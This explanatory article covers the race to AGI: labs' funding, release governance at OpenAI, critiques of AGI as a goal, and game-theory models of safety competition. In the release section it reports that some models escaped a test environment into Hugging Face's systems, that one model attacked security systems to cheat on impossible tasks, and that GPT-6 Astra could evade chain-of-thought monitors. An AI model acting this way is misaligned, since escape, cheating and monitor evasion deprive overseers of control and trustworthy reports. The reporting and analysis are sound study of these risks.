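# The race to artificial general intelligence and the conflict between commercial release and ethics at AI labs

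## What the labs are racing for and how they pay for it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of work. A handful of companies are trying to build it. People in the industry call them frontier labs because they train the most capable AI models of their time, and call their competition the race to AGI, on the assumption that whoever gets there first will gain a very large advantage. The attempt costs far more than grants or donations could cover, so the labs sell chatbots, coding assistants, and "agents" that carry out tasks on a computer. Critics charge that the combination of competition and commercial pressure leads the labs to treat ethical objections as obstacles to get around. How far this is true depends partly on where the money comes from and who inside a lab can stop a release.

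### What counts as AGI

Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) in a 1997 paper, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001. The best-known definition today comes from the 2018 charter of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Because this definition covers only work with economic value, a system could meet it and still fail at things nobody pays for.

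Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind take a psychological approach instead. They divide cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. Testers would give a system tasks it has never seen, give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, and see where the system falls in the human range on each faculty. A score below the median on any faculty would count as a significant weakness. The scheme is still partly a plan, since there are hardly any good tests of attention, learning and social cognition. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) takes a similar approach, using a well-educated adult as the standard, and scores OpenAI's GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%, with long-term memory as the worst gap. Both models are now well behind the most advanced systems.

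People's reactions to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, 2026, depended on which of these definitions they used. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, according to Axios' *Welcome to the AGI era* (2026). Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, said AGI had arrived. Others disagreed. On ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of unfamiliar puzzle environments, Astra scored 99.9% in a set-up adapted to the model and 62.7% in the standard one. ARC Prize, which makes the test, said that even a perfect score would not prove AGI, because the puzzles are closed worlds with fixed goals. Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* reported that the researcher Gary Marcus thought Astra might meet one or two of ten criteria he had drawn up with Miles Brundage.

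The label has also been worth money. OpenAI used to owe Microsoft, its main early backer, a share of its revenue until it reached AGI, so OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration and Microsoft from a late one. The Decoder relayed a report that their agreement required an AGI to generate around $100 billion in returns for early investors. Under terms that Microsoft (2025) published in October 2025, a panel of experts had to verify any declaration. The two companies did not cut the link between AGI and payments until April 2026. Directions on Microsoft (2026), an analysis firm, notes that OpenAI's payments now run through 2030 regardless of its technical progress. Brockman could then call AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", a remark that Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took as a sign that it had become a marketing term. Huang's announcement invites the same suspicion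 because, as TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that 'AGI has arrived'* pointed out, it was also an appeal to bring 400,000 more Nvidia chips online.

When a lab argues that it must hurry because AGI is close, or that everyone must be careful for the same reason, the argument depends heavily on how AGI is defined. Under the economic definition, every agent that takes over paid work brings AGI nearer, while under the psychological one, a single weak faculty can delay it for years. In its charter, OpenAI committed to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first. Nobody can tell when that commitment applies without first settling what AGI is.

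### Who is competing

Five American companies matter most. Four of them released 44 major models between January and November 18, 2026, including twelve in the last six weeks of that period, according to the Indian newspaper report *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (Amar Ujala, 2026). The fifth, Elon Musk's xAI, has belonged to the rocket company SpaceX since February 2026, according to *Five Little Pigs*, a critical Tech Trenches blog post on the labs' finances.

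| Company | Main models | Major models released in 2026, to November 18 | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6 series | 14 | Outside investors, product sales |
| Anthropic | Claude | 12 | Outside investors, product sales |
| Google | Gemini 4 series | 11 | Its parent company, Alphabet |
| Meta | Muse | 7 | Its advertising business |
| xAI | Grok | Not in the count | Outside investors, SpaceX |

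Since October 2025, Microsoft has been free to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. Chinese companies such as Z.ai and Baidu follow closely with cheaper models, some of which anyone may download and run.

As of November 2026, Anthropic is narrowly ahead on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a common independent measure. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that its Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, passing Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Such leads have not lasted. Newsbeast's *Το ατελείωτο «Game of Thrones» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* recounts that OpenAI looked unbeatable until the autumn of 2025, when Google took over, and that by spring Anthropic was earning more than OpenAI from business customers. Public rankings also leave out models the labs have not released. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported that OpenAI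 revealed it had a stronger model days after Astra's launch. International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* observed that no lab has defined what winning means, which could be a benchmark lead, more paying users or a cheaper model.

### From computing power to products

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, which training adjusts repeatedly to improve the model's outputs. More numbers and more training data generally give a better model, but both require more arithmetic, which runs on specialised chips (GPUs) in data centres. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas, its largest training run up to then. Answering users' questions also takes chips. Safety monitoring uses computing power that a lab could otherwise spend on building its next model, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber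 Threshold* put the extra computing load of monitoring during development at 20%.

Google can pay for chips out of Alphabet's cash. OpenAI and Anthropic need investors, some of whom are also suppliers. Amazon planned to put $50 billion into OpenAI, while OpenAI planned to buy two gigawatts' worth of capacity on Amazon's chips. xAI raised $20 billion in a single round, and Anthropic has confidentially submitted draft papers for a stock market listing, according to Outlook India. The need for capital on this scale also drove OpenAI to change from a charity towards a company with shareholders.

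Investors expect a return, but not every lab earns enough yet to provide one. By Tech Trenches' figures, xAI spent about three dollars for each dollar it took in during 2025, losing $6.4 billion on revenue of $3.2 billion. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, privately doubted in early 2026 whether the company could pay for its future computing contracts unless revenue grew faster, according to reports that Newsbeast summarised. Anthropic, by contrast, met its target of $30 billion in annual revenue eight months early. The industry is also borrowing to fund much of its construction, and The National's *Next phase of AI race is being decided in boardrooms* (2025) notes that the loans pay off only if customers actually use the tools.

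The remaining source of money is products. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. OpenAI sells subscriptions to individuals and companies, and it sells software developers access to its models. *The Work Now Within Reach* (Friar, 2026), published five days after Astra's release, presented the company as built to turn research progress into benefits for people and businesses. But Newsbeast reported that many IT departments now avoid long commitments to one supplier so that they can switch when the ranking changes. A lab that holds back a finished model for three months of further testing may lose these customers.

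AI labs face two separate pressures. One is the belief that the first company to reach AGI will gain an enormous prize. The other is the need of any business with large bills to ship its product before a competitor does, which would be just as strong if the company had no interest in AGI.

### One model from training to release

Deployment means making a model available for use, including by a lab's own staff. Most frontier labs govern it with a safety framework, a published policy on which model capabilities require which safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. In each area, a model that reaches the "High" threshold must have adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" must also have them during development.

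In July 2026, while OpenAI was still training GPT-6 Astra, other OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and held back certain larger runs for later versions until it had set stricter security requirements, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). In late September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that a lab should have to produce structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and reward.

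In the capability tests that followed, staff and outside experts had Astra attack well-defended software. It found previously unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level. The 2025 framework called for a halt to development at that level until OpenAI had specified matching safeguards. OpenAI delayed parts of the work for several weeks, strengthened its protections, and then judged them sufficient.

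Reviewers can also object to a model's internal use. OpenAI now runs an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model keeps to what its developers and users intend, and a bad result can block staff from using the model at all. The company had reason to add this test. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how an earlier model, trained for long tasks, failed during staff use in ways that OpenAI's tests had missed, which led the company to suspend access.

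Reviewers saw mixed results before the public release. In tests designed to trick it, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed requests for help with hacking, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When given impossible tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems, Sol attempted an attack in 56% of runs and Astra in none. But Astra was harder to monitor. OpenAI relies heavily on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out on the way to an answer. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI admitted that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when testers instructed it to.

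OpenAI published this weakness and released the model anyway, first to selected organisations and then to paying customers. It limited the strongest hacking abilities to a small group of testers. OpenAI argued that the evasions came from tests in which staff had asked for them, and that Astra broke fewer rules overall. This defence is fair but limited, because monitoring is meant for when a model stops behaving well, and good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of what the model would do then.

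According to OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews the evidence before a release and can recommend approval, further tests or stronger protections. The company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation. A board committee oversees the result, and Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, writes that this committee "supposedly" has the power to halt a release. After release, other teams monitor how people use the model, enforce the usage rules and report back. Since November 2026, four outside organisations have also had access to OpenAI's internal material. They can publish findings, though OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, judged that this is less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Someone at OpenAI who objects to a release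 can therefore raise the concern at every stage, but the executives who normally make the final decision are also responsible for revenue.

### Ethics staff and safety staff

The people who raise objections inside labs have mostly worked in two separate camps. Ethics staff, often in what companies call a responsible AI team, have dealt with harms that products cause now, such as biased outputs, invasions of privacy and damage to users. Safety staff have dealt with accidents, misuse and, in the extreme case, systems that escape human control. The charge that labs evade ethics covers both camps' concerns, since each objects that a system may wrong or harm people. The line between the camps is not sharp. Josh Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, argued at an OpenAI Forum event that safety is a social problem as well as a technical one and needs democratic input on how much risk is acceptable.

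OpenAI reserves its Preparedness Framework for "severe harm", which it defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A reviewer who finds that a model gives worse medical advice to speakers of one dialect cannot invoke the framework. OpenAI deals with lesser harms in other ways. For example, it tested how consistently Astra kept to age-appropriate limits with users under 18. But there is no comparable published threshold at which findings about lesser harms must delay a release.

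The boundary can also move, as it did in April 2025, when OpenAI revised the framework and stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk, Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. Manipulation now appears again in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate policy that the company wrote to satisfy Californian and European law. The policy also lists cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but not bias. Even for manipulation, OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and expects to rely mainly on monitoring after release.

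## The claim that developers treat ethics as an obstacle, and the replies to it

The charge that AI developers treat ethics as an obstacle predates all of these policies. In January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Axios' *In AI arms race, ethics may be the first casualty* warned that the pressure to beat competitors could override the industry's pledges to deploy AI responsibly. People who repeat the charge mean at least three different things by it, and they often treat evidence for one as proof of the others.

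### Three readings of the claim

The charge may be that developers believe ethics slows innovation. The evidence for this is what they say and write, and the best evidence is internal messages and sworn testimony, because executives write public statements partly for investors and regulators.

The claim may be about power, since reviewers can object to a release but cannot stop it. Researchers call the extreme case, in which oversight formally exists but has little effect on decisions, ethics suppression. Testing the claim requires a record of particular objections that shows who raised each one, who could overrule it and whether anything changed. An organisation chart is not enough. Such records are probably incomplete, because staff who expect to lose stop objecting. A reviewer who loses every argument might also have been wrong every time, though this becomes harder to believe as the number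 of overruled objections grows.

The claim may instead be that companies release products earlier, or with less testing, than they otherwise would. Checking this requires a comparison with a release that never happened. The closest available evidence is a launch date that a company brought forward after a rival's launch, a test that it promised and skipped, or a drop in the weeks of testing from one model to the next. The drop is weak evidence on its own, since automated tests keep getting faster.

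Any of these claims can be true without the others. Executives who care about ethics may release early because they fear that a less careful rival will get there first, which is how a race to the bottom starts, while an executive who despises ethics reviews may release late because the lawyers insist. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group can only recommend, which fits the claim about power, yet GPT-6 Astra's test results did delay parts of the work. That delay does not resolve the question about timing, which is whether Astra would have come out even later without Google and Anthropic close behind.

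### What developers say about ethics

The bluntest statement of the belief that ethics is an obstacle comes from an investor, Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. In "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", published in October 2023, he wrote that his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people. His list of those ideas, which 404 Media quoted, includes "social responsibility", "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "risk management", along with existential risk and the precautionary principle. He argued that because AI could save lives, slowing it down lets people die, which he called "a form of murder".

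This is about as clear as evidence for the belief gets, but it concerns only Andreessen, who does not run a lab. He also may not have meant everything in his manifesto literally. *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (Axios, 2023) pointed out that his firm has a written code of ethics and that he sat on the board of Meta, which employed a large trust and safety staff.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in March 2025, describes safety as core to the company's mission and holds that, if AI improves gradually, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". This official position rejects Andreessen's view that safety and deployment are in conflict, but it can be used to dismiss objections just as effectively. If releasing a model makes the world safer, a reviewer who asks for a three-month delay is asking for less safety, and the burden of proof shifts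 to the reviewer.

Lab leaders have been less supportive of regulation than of ethics in general. AI Now Institute's *AI's False Gods* (2025), a report by a research group critical of the technology industry, notes that Sam Altman told Congress that regulation was essential and that fifteen months later OpenAI was lobbying against a minor safety provision. Anthropic first opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required documentation and reviews from the largest AI companies. It later wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that it was not certain. AI Now treats this record as revealing the industry's real attitude. That goes too far, because a person can take a harm seriously and still think a particular law is a bad way to prevent it. But general support for ethics commits a company to very little until somebody proposes to make it binding, so companies'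 responses to actual bills are better evidence of their views than their general statements.

A loud group of investors therefore shows more contempt for ethics than the labs do in their stated views. The claims about power and timing can be true even if developers do not hold ethics in contempt, and they are harder to dismiss.

### Criticism of AGI as a goal

Andreessen and the people who want to pause AI agree that AI will determine the fate of civilization. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) noted a separate camp, many of them academics, who dismiss both sides as "AI hype". Several of these critics think the goal of AGI itself pushes ethical questions aside.

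Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the research institute DAIR, and the philosopher Émile P. Torres made this case in a 2024 paper. They argue, in part, that engineers can test a system with a specific application because they know what it is for and the conditions in which it has to work. AGI has no specified use, so, according to the paper's abstract, nobody can properly test it for safety.

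Gebru and Torres trace the goal of AGI to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* summarises their argument that discriminatory attitudes remain widespread among people building AGI, and that these people use the language of safety and of benefiting humanity to evade accountability. "TESCREAL" is Gebru and Torres's acronym for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism.

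Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, objects that the label covers both Andreessen and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants AI research to stop indefinitely because he thinks nobody knows how to build an AGI that would not wipe out humanity. Brennan grants that the two share premises, such as that human minds are not unique, but thinks Torres's real disagreement with longtermists is about facts, chiefly how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. Brennan has the better argument on the history. An idea's origin does not make it wrong, and a label that fits both men is little help in predicting what a lab will do when someone objects to a release.

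The engineering argument is stronger. Labs test particular models, not "AGI", for particular abilities, such as attacking well-defended software. But people use a general model in situations that nobody listed beforehand, as OpenAI found with its model for long tasks.

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, leave eugenics aside and ask whether AGI is a useful thing to aim at. The sixteen authors, some of whom work at Google and Hugging Face, describe six traps that they think talk of AGI makes worse:

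- Researchers seem to agree on a goal when they mean different things by it.
- Vague concepts produce claims that no experiment could refute.
- Political and ethical choices pass for technical ones.
- Money, fashion or luck selects goals that have little merit.
- Developers rely on a system's generality to put off deciding what it is for, which the authors call "generality debt".
- The affected communities, and experts from other fields, have no part in choosing the goals.

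Generality debt bears most directly on ethics. A hospital that orders software for reading X-rays has to say which patients the software must work for, so somebody can check whether it does. A company building a general-purpose model can postpone such decisions, often until after release.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to pursue many specific goals and to let more people choose them. They concede that they cannot rule out that a better definition of AGI would avoid the traps. But they argue that people like AGI as a goal because it is a single unifying vision, which is hard to combine with many separate ones, and that the term has gathered too much hype for any definition to fix. Google DeepMind's ten-faculty scheme, a fair test of this argument, removes much of the vagueness but does not settle who should choose the faculties or why they should be the goal.

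None of this shows that any lab released anything too early. The AI Now Institute comes closer to explaining how ethical objections could be overridden when it calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". If AGI will solve humanity's hardest problems, almost any present harm looks small beside it. Its example is Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who played down the climate harm of data centres, arguing that people will not organise themselves to stop climate change anyway, so AGI has the best chance of solving it. Parts of the institute's report have dated badly. It stressed the "shallowness" of AI models and cited a survey in which 76% of respondents doubted that scaling up current methods would produce AGI. But the argument about priorities does not depend on AI being weak, because people will set aside objections more easily for a technology that really can cure diseases.

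Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, makes a related complaint from nearly the opposite starting point, since he thinks AI may become powerful enough to cause human extinction. In 2025 he told the Financial Times, as TechSpot reported, that the race pushes the leading labs to make AI more intelligent without putting enough emphasis and investment into safety research. His criticism concerns how labs divide their money and effort, so it doesn't depend on bad intentions, and outsiders could check it if the labs published those budgets. Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, with nearly $30 million to do safety research away from commercial pressure. xAI raised more than 600 times that amount in one funding round.

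AI Now would not welcome him as an ally. It argues that people who warn of extinction have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry by making its products sound all-powerful.

### The case for releasing quickly

Delay also leads to deaths and lost income. Brennan makes this point more carefully than Andreessen, in reply to Torres's call to slow or halt technological innovation. Through most of history only half of all children lived to 15, and now 96% do. Economic growth is the only lasting way out of mass poverty that anyone has found. If AI brings a cure forward by a year, delaying AI means that people the cure would have saved that year die instead.

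This is correct, and it is possible to say roughly when the price is worth paying. Suppose that a delay of *d* months gives up benefits worth *b* a month, and that the extra testing lowers the probability of a harm of size *H* by Δ*p*. Waiting is worthwhile if

Δ*p* × *H* > *b* × *d*.

In a hypothetical case, a model would save 1,000 lives a month, so delaying its release by three months for testing would mean 3,000 more deaths. If the testing lowers the chance of an accident that kills a million people by one percentage point, it saves 10,000 lives on average, and the lab should wait. If it lowers the chance by a tenth of a point, it saves 1,000 on average, and the lab should release the model.

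Andreessen counts only the right-hand side. He also assumes a large *b*, which is more plausible for a medical breakthrough than for a slightly better coding assistant. In a close race, *b* is smaller than it looks, because users who have to wait three months for one lab's model can use a rival's that is nearly as good. The delay may therefore do the public very little harm even if the lab loses many customers. The argument from lives and income is much stronger against an industry-wide halt than against one company testing for longer.

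A different defence is that releasing in steps teaches developers things that testing cannot. OpenAI, which calls this iterative deployment, reasons that if AGI arrived in one sudden jump, developers could only practise for it by treating weaker systems with exaggerated caution. But if each system is only somewhat more capable than the last, OpenAI argues, the way to make the next one safe is to watch how people use the current one, and society also has time to adapt. Two years after it opened its models to outside developers in 2020, OpenAI reported that misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most.

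The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards extinction as a likely result of building superintelligence, rejects the whole approach. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”* argues that if there is a decent chance that superintelligence will kill everyone, a developer should wait until it knows how to prevent this, because trial and error requires survivors who can learn from the error. OpenAI partly agrees. It accepts that some future models may be too risky for general release and says it may limit those models to controlled settings or trusted users.

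For today's models, OpenAI's argument is good but limited. It supports small steps with time to learn between them, and a race shortens that time. Four companies released twelve major models in six weeks of autumn 2026, which leaves little time to study one before the next arrives. Learning from use also does not always require public release. The failures of July 2026 were found while only staff had access.

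Developers also argue that customers want reliable products, so making a product safer also helps profits. OpenAI found in its 2022 review that basic safety research had made its systems more commercially useful. A bank will not keep paying for an assistant that invents account balances. The argument is weaker when the person harmed is not the customer, as when an employer's biased screening software rejects a job applicant.

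Fear of embarrassment can also make AI companies more cautious. According to Axios, bad experiences such as Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which users got to repeat racist statements in 2016, made the big companies reluctant to release their most advanced systems. But smaller companies had less reputation to lose, and although some customers pay for reliability, others prefer products that refuse fewer requests. OpenAI built safeguards into its image generator Dall-E 2, but Stable Diffusion then drew attention away from it by offering a similar service with far fewer limits.

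### GPT-2 and the warnings that came too early

Advocates of fast release also say that past warnings proved exaggerated, and they usually cite GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. It could write several fairly coherent paragraphs, and OpenAI at first withheld the full version because people might use it to produce deceptive or abusive text on a large scale. OpenAI released a version with 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) alongside the announcement, then versions with 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November.

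According to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), many researchers saw OpenAI's release plan as a publicity stunt that also made its results harder to verify, while people working on AI policy mostly approved. In August OpenAI wrote that malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version, or a finding by one of its research partners, could change its plan to publish the largest version.

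In November 2019, OpenAI reported that people in a Cornell University survey gave text from the largest GPT-2 model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, only slightly above the 6.72 for the next size down. The medium model scored 6.07. Another partner, the Middlebury Institute, showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadism. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the largest model's text, a rate the company considered too low to rely on detection alone. However, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

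Jack Clark, who worked on the release and later co-founded Anthropic, looked back on it five years later in *Import AI 375* (Clark, 2024). He wrote that every misuse OpenAI had listed, from fake news articles to automated spam, eventually happened, but mostly with much better systems that came out far later, and that it did less damage than he had expected. The most disruptive use, which OpenAI had not listed, was cheap, low-grade text that people publish to make money. Clark also thought that OpenAI had run too few experiments to back its warnings. For instance, it had tested whether readers could tell synthetic news from real news, but not whether the model could impersonate anyone.

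So the warnings were right about the kinds of harm but wrong about their timing and severity. Holding the model back probably didn't prevent much. Other groups had released larger language models by November 2019, and little misuse had been found by then. Clark suspects that the secrecy even encouraged copies, because people wanted to prove OpenAI wrong. He also estimated that training a GPT-2 model cost about $50,000 in 2019 and about $250 by 2024, so withholding a model gains some time, but not much.

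OpenAI now cites GPT-2 as a case of outsized caution that it has since abandoned. Miles Brundage, who took part in the discussions about the release and later led OpenAI's policy research, disputes this. According to Fortune (2025), he said that OpenAI had released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step, which is exactly what it now calls iterative deployment. Brundage is right about the procedure, since OpenAI published a small version, studied it and then published a larger one. But unlike later releases, GPT-2 had no customers waiting for it. OpenAI did not open its models to outside developers until June 2020, so the episode shows how the company behaved when caution meant losing some goodwill among researchers and almost no revenue.

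### Four possible drivers

When executives overrule an objection, the simplest explanation is that they thought it was wrong. If they were under pressure, it could have come from the rewards they expect from AGI, ordinary competition between products, the need for capital or rivalry between states, each of which would leave different evidence.

| Driver | What it would lead one to expect | What would count against it |
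|---|---|---|
| The AGI prize | Haste in training and internal use, even for models that nobody can buy; executives give up revenue to reach AGI sooner | The company rushes out a product that does nothing for its research |
| Ordinary product competition | Launch dates move when a rival launches; companies with no interest in AGI do the same | The haste continues where the company has no rival |
| Need for capital | Launches and bold claims cluster before funding rounds, share listings and contract deadlines | Companies with plenty of cash hurry just as much |
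| Rivalry between states | Governments press for speed; the company gives up sales for the sake of national advantage | Executives cite China to lawmakers but discuss only American rivals among themselves |

The AGI prize and the need for capital are the hardest motives to separate, because labs raise money by promising AGI. A chief executive who tells investors that AGI is two years away may believe it, need the money, or both. How the lab uses its chips is better evidence than what its chief executive says. A lab that restricts paying users so that it has more chips for training is behaving as though the prize matters most. Google and Meta can pay for AI out of their other businesses, so if they override objections as often as OpenAI does, a shortage of capital cannot be the main reason.

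When several factors influence a decision, it helps to ask whether the outcome would have been different without each one.

Companies can use rivalry between states as an argument without acting on it. AI Now found that industry lobbyists had cited a race with China since the mid-2010s to oppose measures including a federal data protection law and a 2022 package of antitrust reforms, neither of which had much to do with AGI. But the pressure from government is real. In January 2025 President Trump made it official policy to sustain American dominance in AI. Export controls are a better test of companies' motives than speeches, because they put national advantage in conflict with sales. When the United States restricted exports of advanced chips, Nvidia and Oracle stood to lose a large market, and both were deeply unhappy about the rules.

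## Why competition can make a careful company take more risk

None of these four pressures requires careless executives. Economists have built models of the race in which every company fears a disaster, judges the danger correctly, and still takes more risk than it would without competitors. They solve most of these models by finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no company can gain by changing only its own. If a lab skimps on testing in such an equilibrium, it does so because testing more would leave it worse off by its own standards if its rivals changed nothing. The models show which facts the argument depends on, but they can't show that real labs behave this way.

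### The first model

The argument goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. It models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster.

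A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team cuts its safety level by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning in place of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut adds *ε* to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

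*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*),

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With *μ* and *e* both equal to 1, two teams choose *s* = 0.5, which means a 50% chance of disaster, and five teams run an 80% chance. If the two teams' enmity drops by half, they take full precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that information makes the race more dangerous. When everyone's capabilities are public, the leading team can be only as careful as its lead allows, and in the two-team example the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%. In 2013 they thought real teams were close to having no information, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Labs now follow each other's benchmark scores closely.

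This reasoning holds only if safety work always slows a team down. OpenAI found that basic safety research made its models more useful to customers, which is a counterexample for some kinds of safety work, but probably not for an extra three months of testing.

### Speed, safety and the number of firms

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety delays AGI but lowers the risk of "doom", meaning an existential catastrophe. They assume that firms see enormous value in being first, and that a catastrophe hurts every firm, whichever one causes it.

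If more firms share a fixed pool of industry resources, total spending on speed rises, and so does the risk of doom once AGI arrives. When the number of firms passes a critical level, a firm's expected value from achieving AGI turns from positive to negative, but firms race anyway. Wioletta Dziuda explains in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, that a firm that stays out still suffers the catastrophe, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

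Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of doom depends on whether the number of competitors is above or below the critical number. When there are few competitors, firms can spend the extra resources on safety as well as speed, so the risk can fall, but when there are many, the risk rises. A cap on computing power, which many people propose to slow AI down, could therefore increase the risk when there are few competitors.

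Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm can gain by committing itself to a slower, safer approach if its rivals believe the commitment, because they should then slow down too. Rules that bind every firm can have the same effect. A chief executive who asks for regulation while spending billions on the race may therefore be sincere, since the rules would also restrain the competitors that would otherwise gain from the company's caution.

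### A worked example

A much simpler race shows the mechanism. It is only an illustration, not the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. Each of *n* firms puts a share *s* of its effort into speed and the rest into safety. Its chance of winning is its own *s* divided by the total for all firms. If it wins, its chance of causing a disaster is also *s*. A safe win is worth 1, and both losing and causing a disaster are worth 0. A firm therefore expects

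(*s* / total) × (1 − *s*).

More speed raises the first factor and lowers the second. To find the equilibrium, set the derivative with respect to the firm's own *s* to zero, holding its rivals fixed, and then let all the firms be alike. This gives *n*(1 − 2*s*) = 1 − *s*, and so

*s* = (*n* − 1) / (2*n* − 1).

In the model, each firm puts 33% of its effort into speed when two firms compete, 40% when three do and 44% when five do. The winner's chance of causing a disaster equals the share of effort it put into speed, so these percentages are also the chances that the race ends in disaster. A firm with no rivals would win at any speed, so it could put almost all its effort into safety.

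Both firms in a two-firm race would prefer to go slower. If each keeps to *s* = 10%, each has a 50% chance of winning and a 90% chance of then succeeding, so its expected payoff is 0.45, compared with 0.33 in the equilibrium. Suppose they informally agree on 10%. If one firm quietly moves to 23%, its chance of winning rises to about 70% and its chance of success after winning falls to 77%. Its expected payoff rises to about 0.54, while the other firm's falls to 0.27. Each firm can work out that the other would gain by doing this, so neither has much reason to trust the agreement, and both drift back up to 33%.

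A penalty worth a tenth of the prize would be enough to hold the two firms to their agreement, but someone would have to detect any breach and collect the penalty.

### A disaster that also hurts the company

An obvious objection is that a disaster in this example costs a firm no more than losing does. Real executives would expect lawsuits and ruin, or in the extreme case their own deaths. The example can allow for this by adding a cost *D* that a disaster imposes on every firm, measured against the value of winning. The equilibrium becomes

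*s* = (*n* − 1) / (2*n* − 1 + *nD*).

The table compares the original example with one in which *D* = 1, so each firm would lose as much from a disaster as it would gain from a safe win.

| Firms | Chance of disaster, *D* = 0 | Chance of disaster, *D* = 1 | What each firm expects, *D* = 1 | What a firm expects if it drops out and the others carry on, *D* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 20% | 0.20 | −0.20 |
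| 3 | 40% | 25% | 0.00 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 43% | 27% | −0.09 | −0.27 |
| 5 | 44% | 29% | −0.14 | −0.29 |

Fear of disaster does slow firms down. If two firms think a disaster is 3.5 times as bad as winning is good, they settle at a 10% risk without any agreement. But adding competitors still raises the risk. With four or more firms, each expects the race to leave it worse off, but expects to lose even more by dropping out. This threshold resembles the critical number in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, except that here taking part in the race becomes a losing bet even though winning is still worthwhile.

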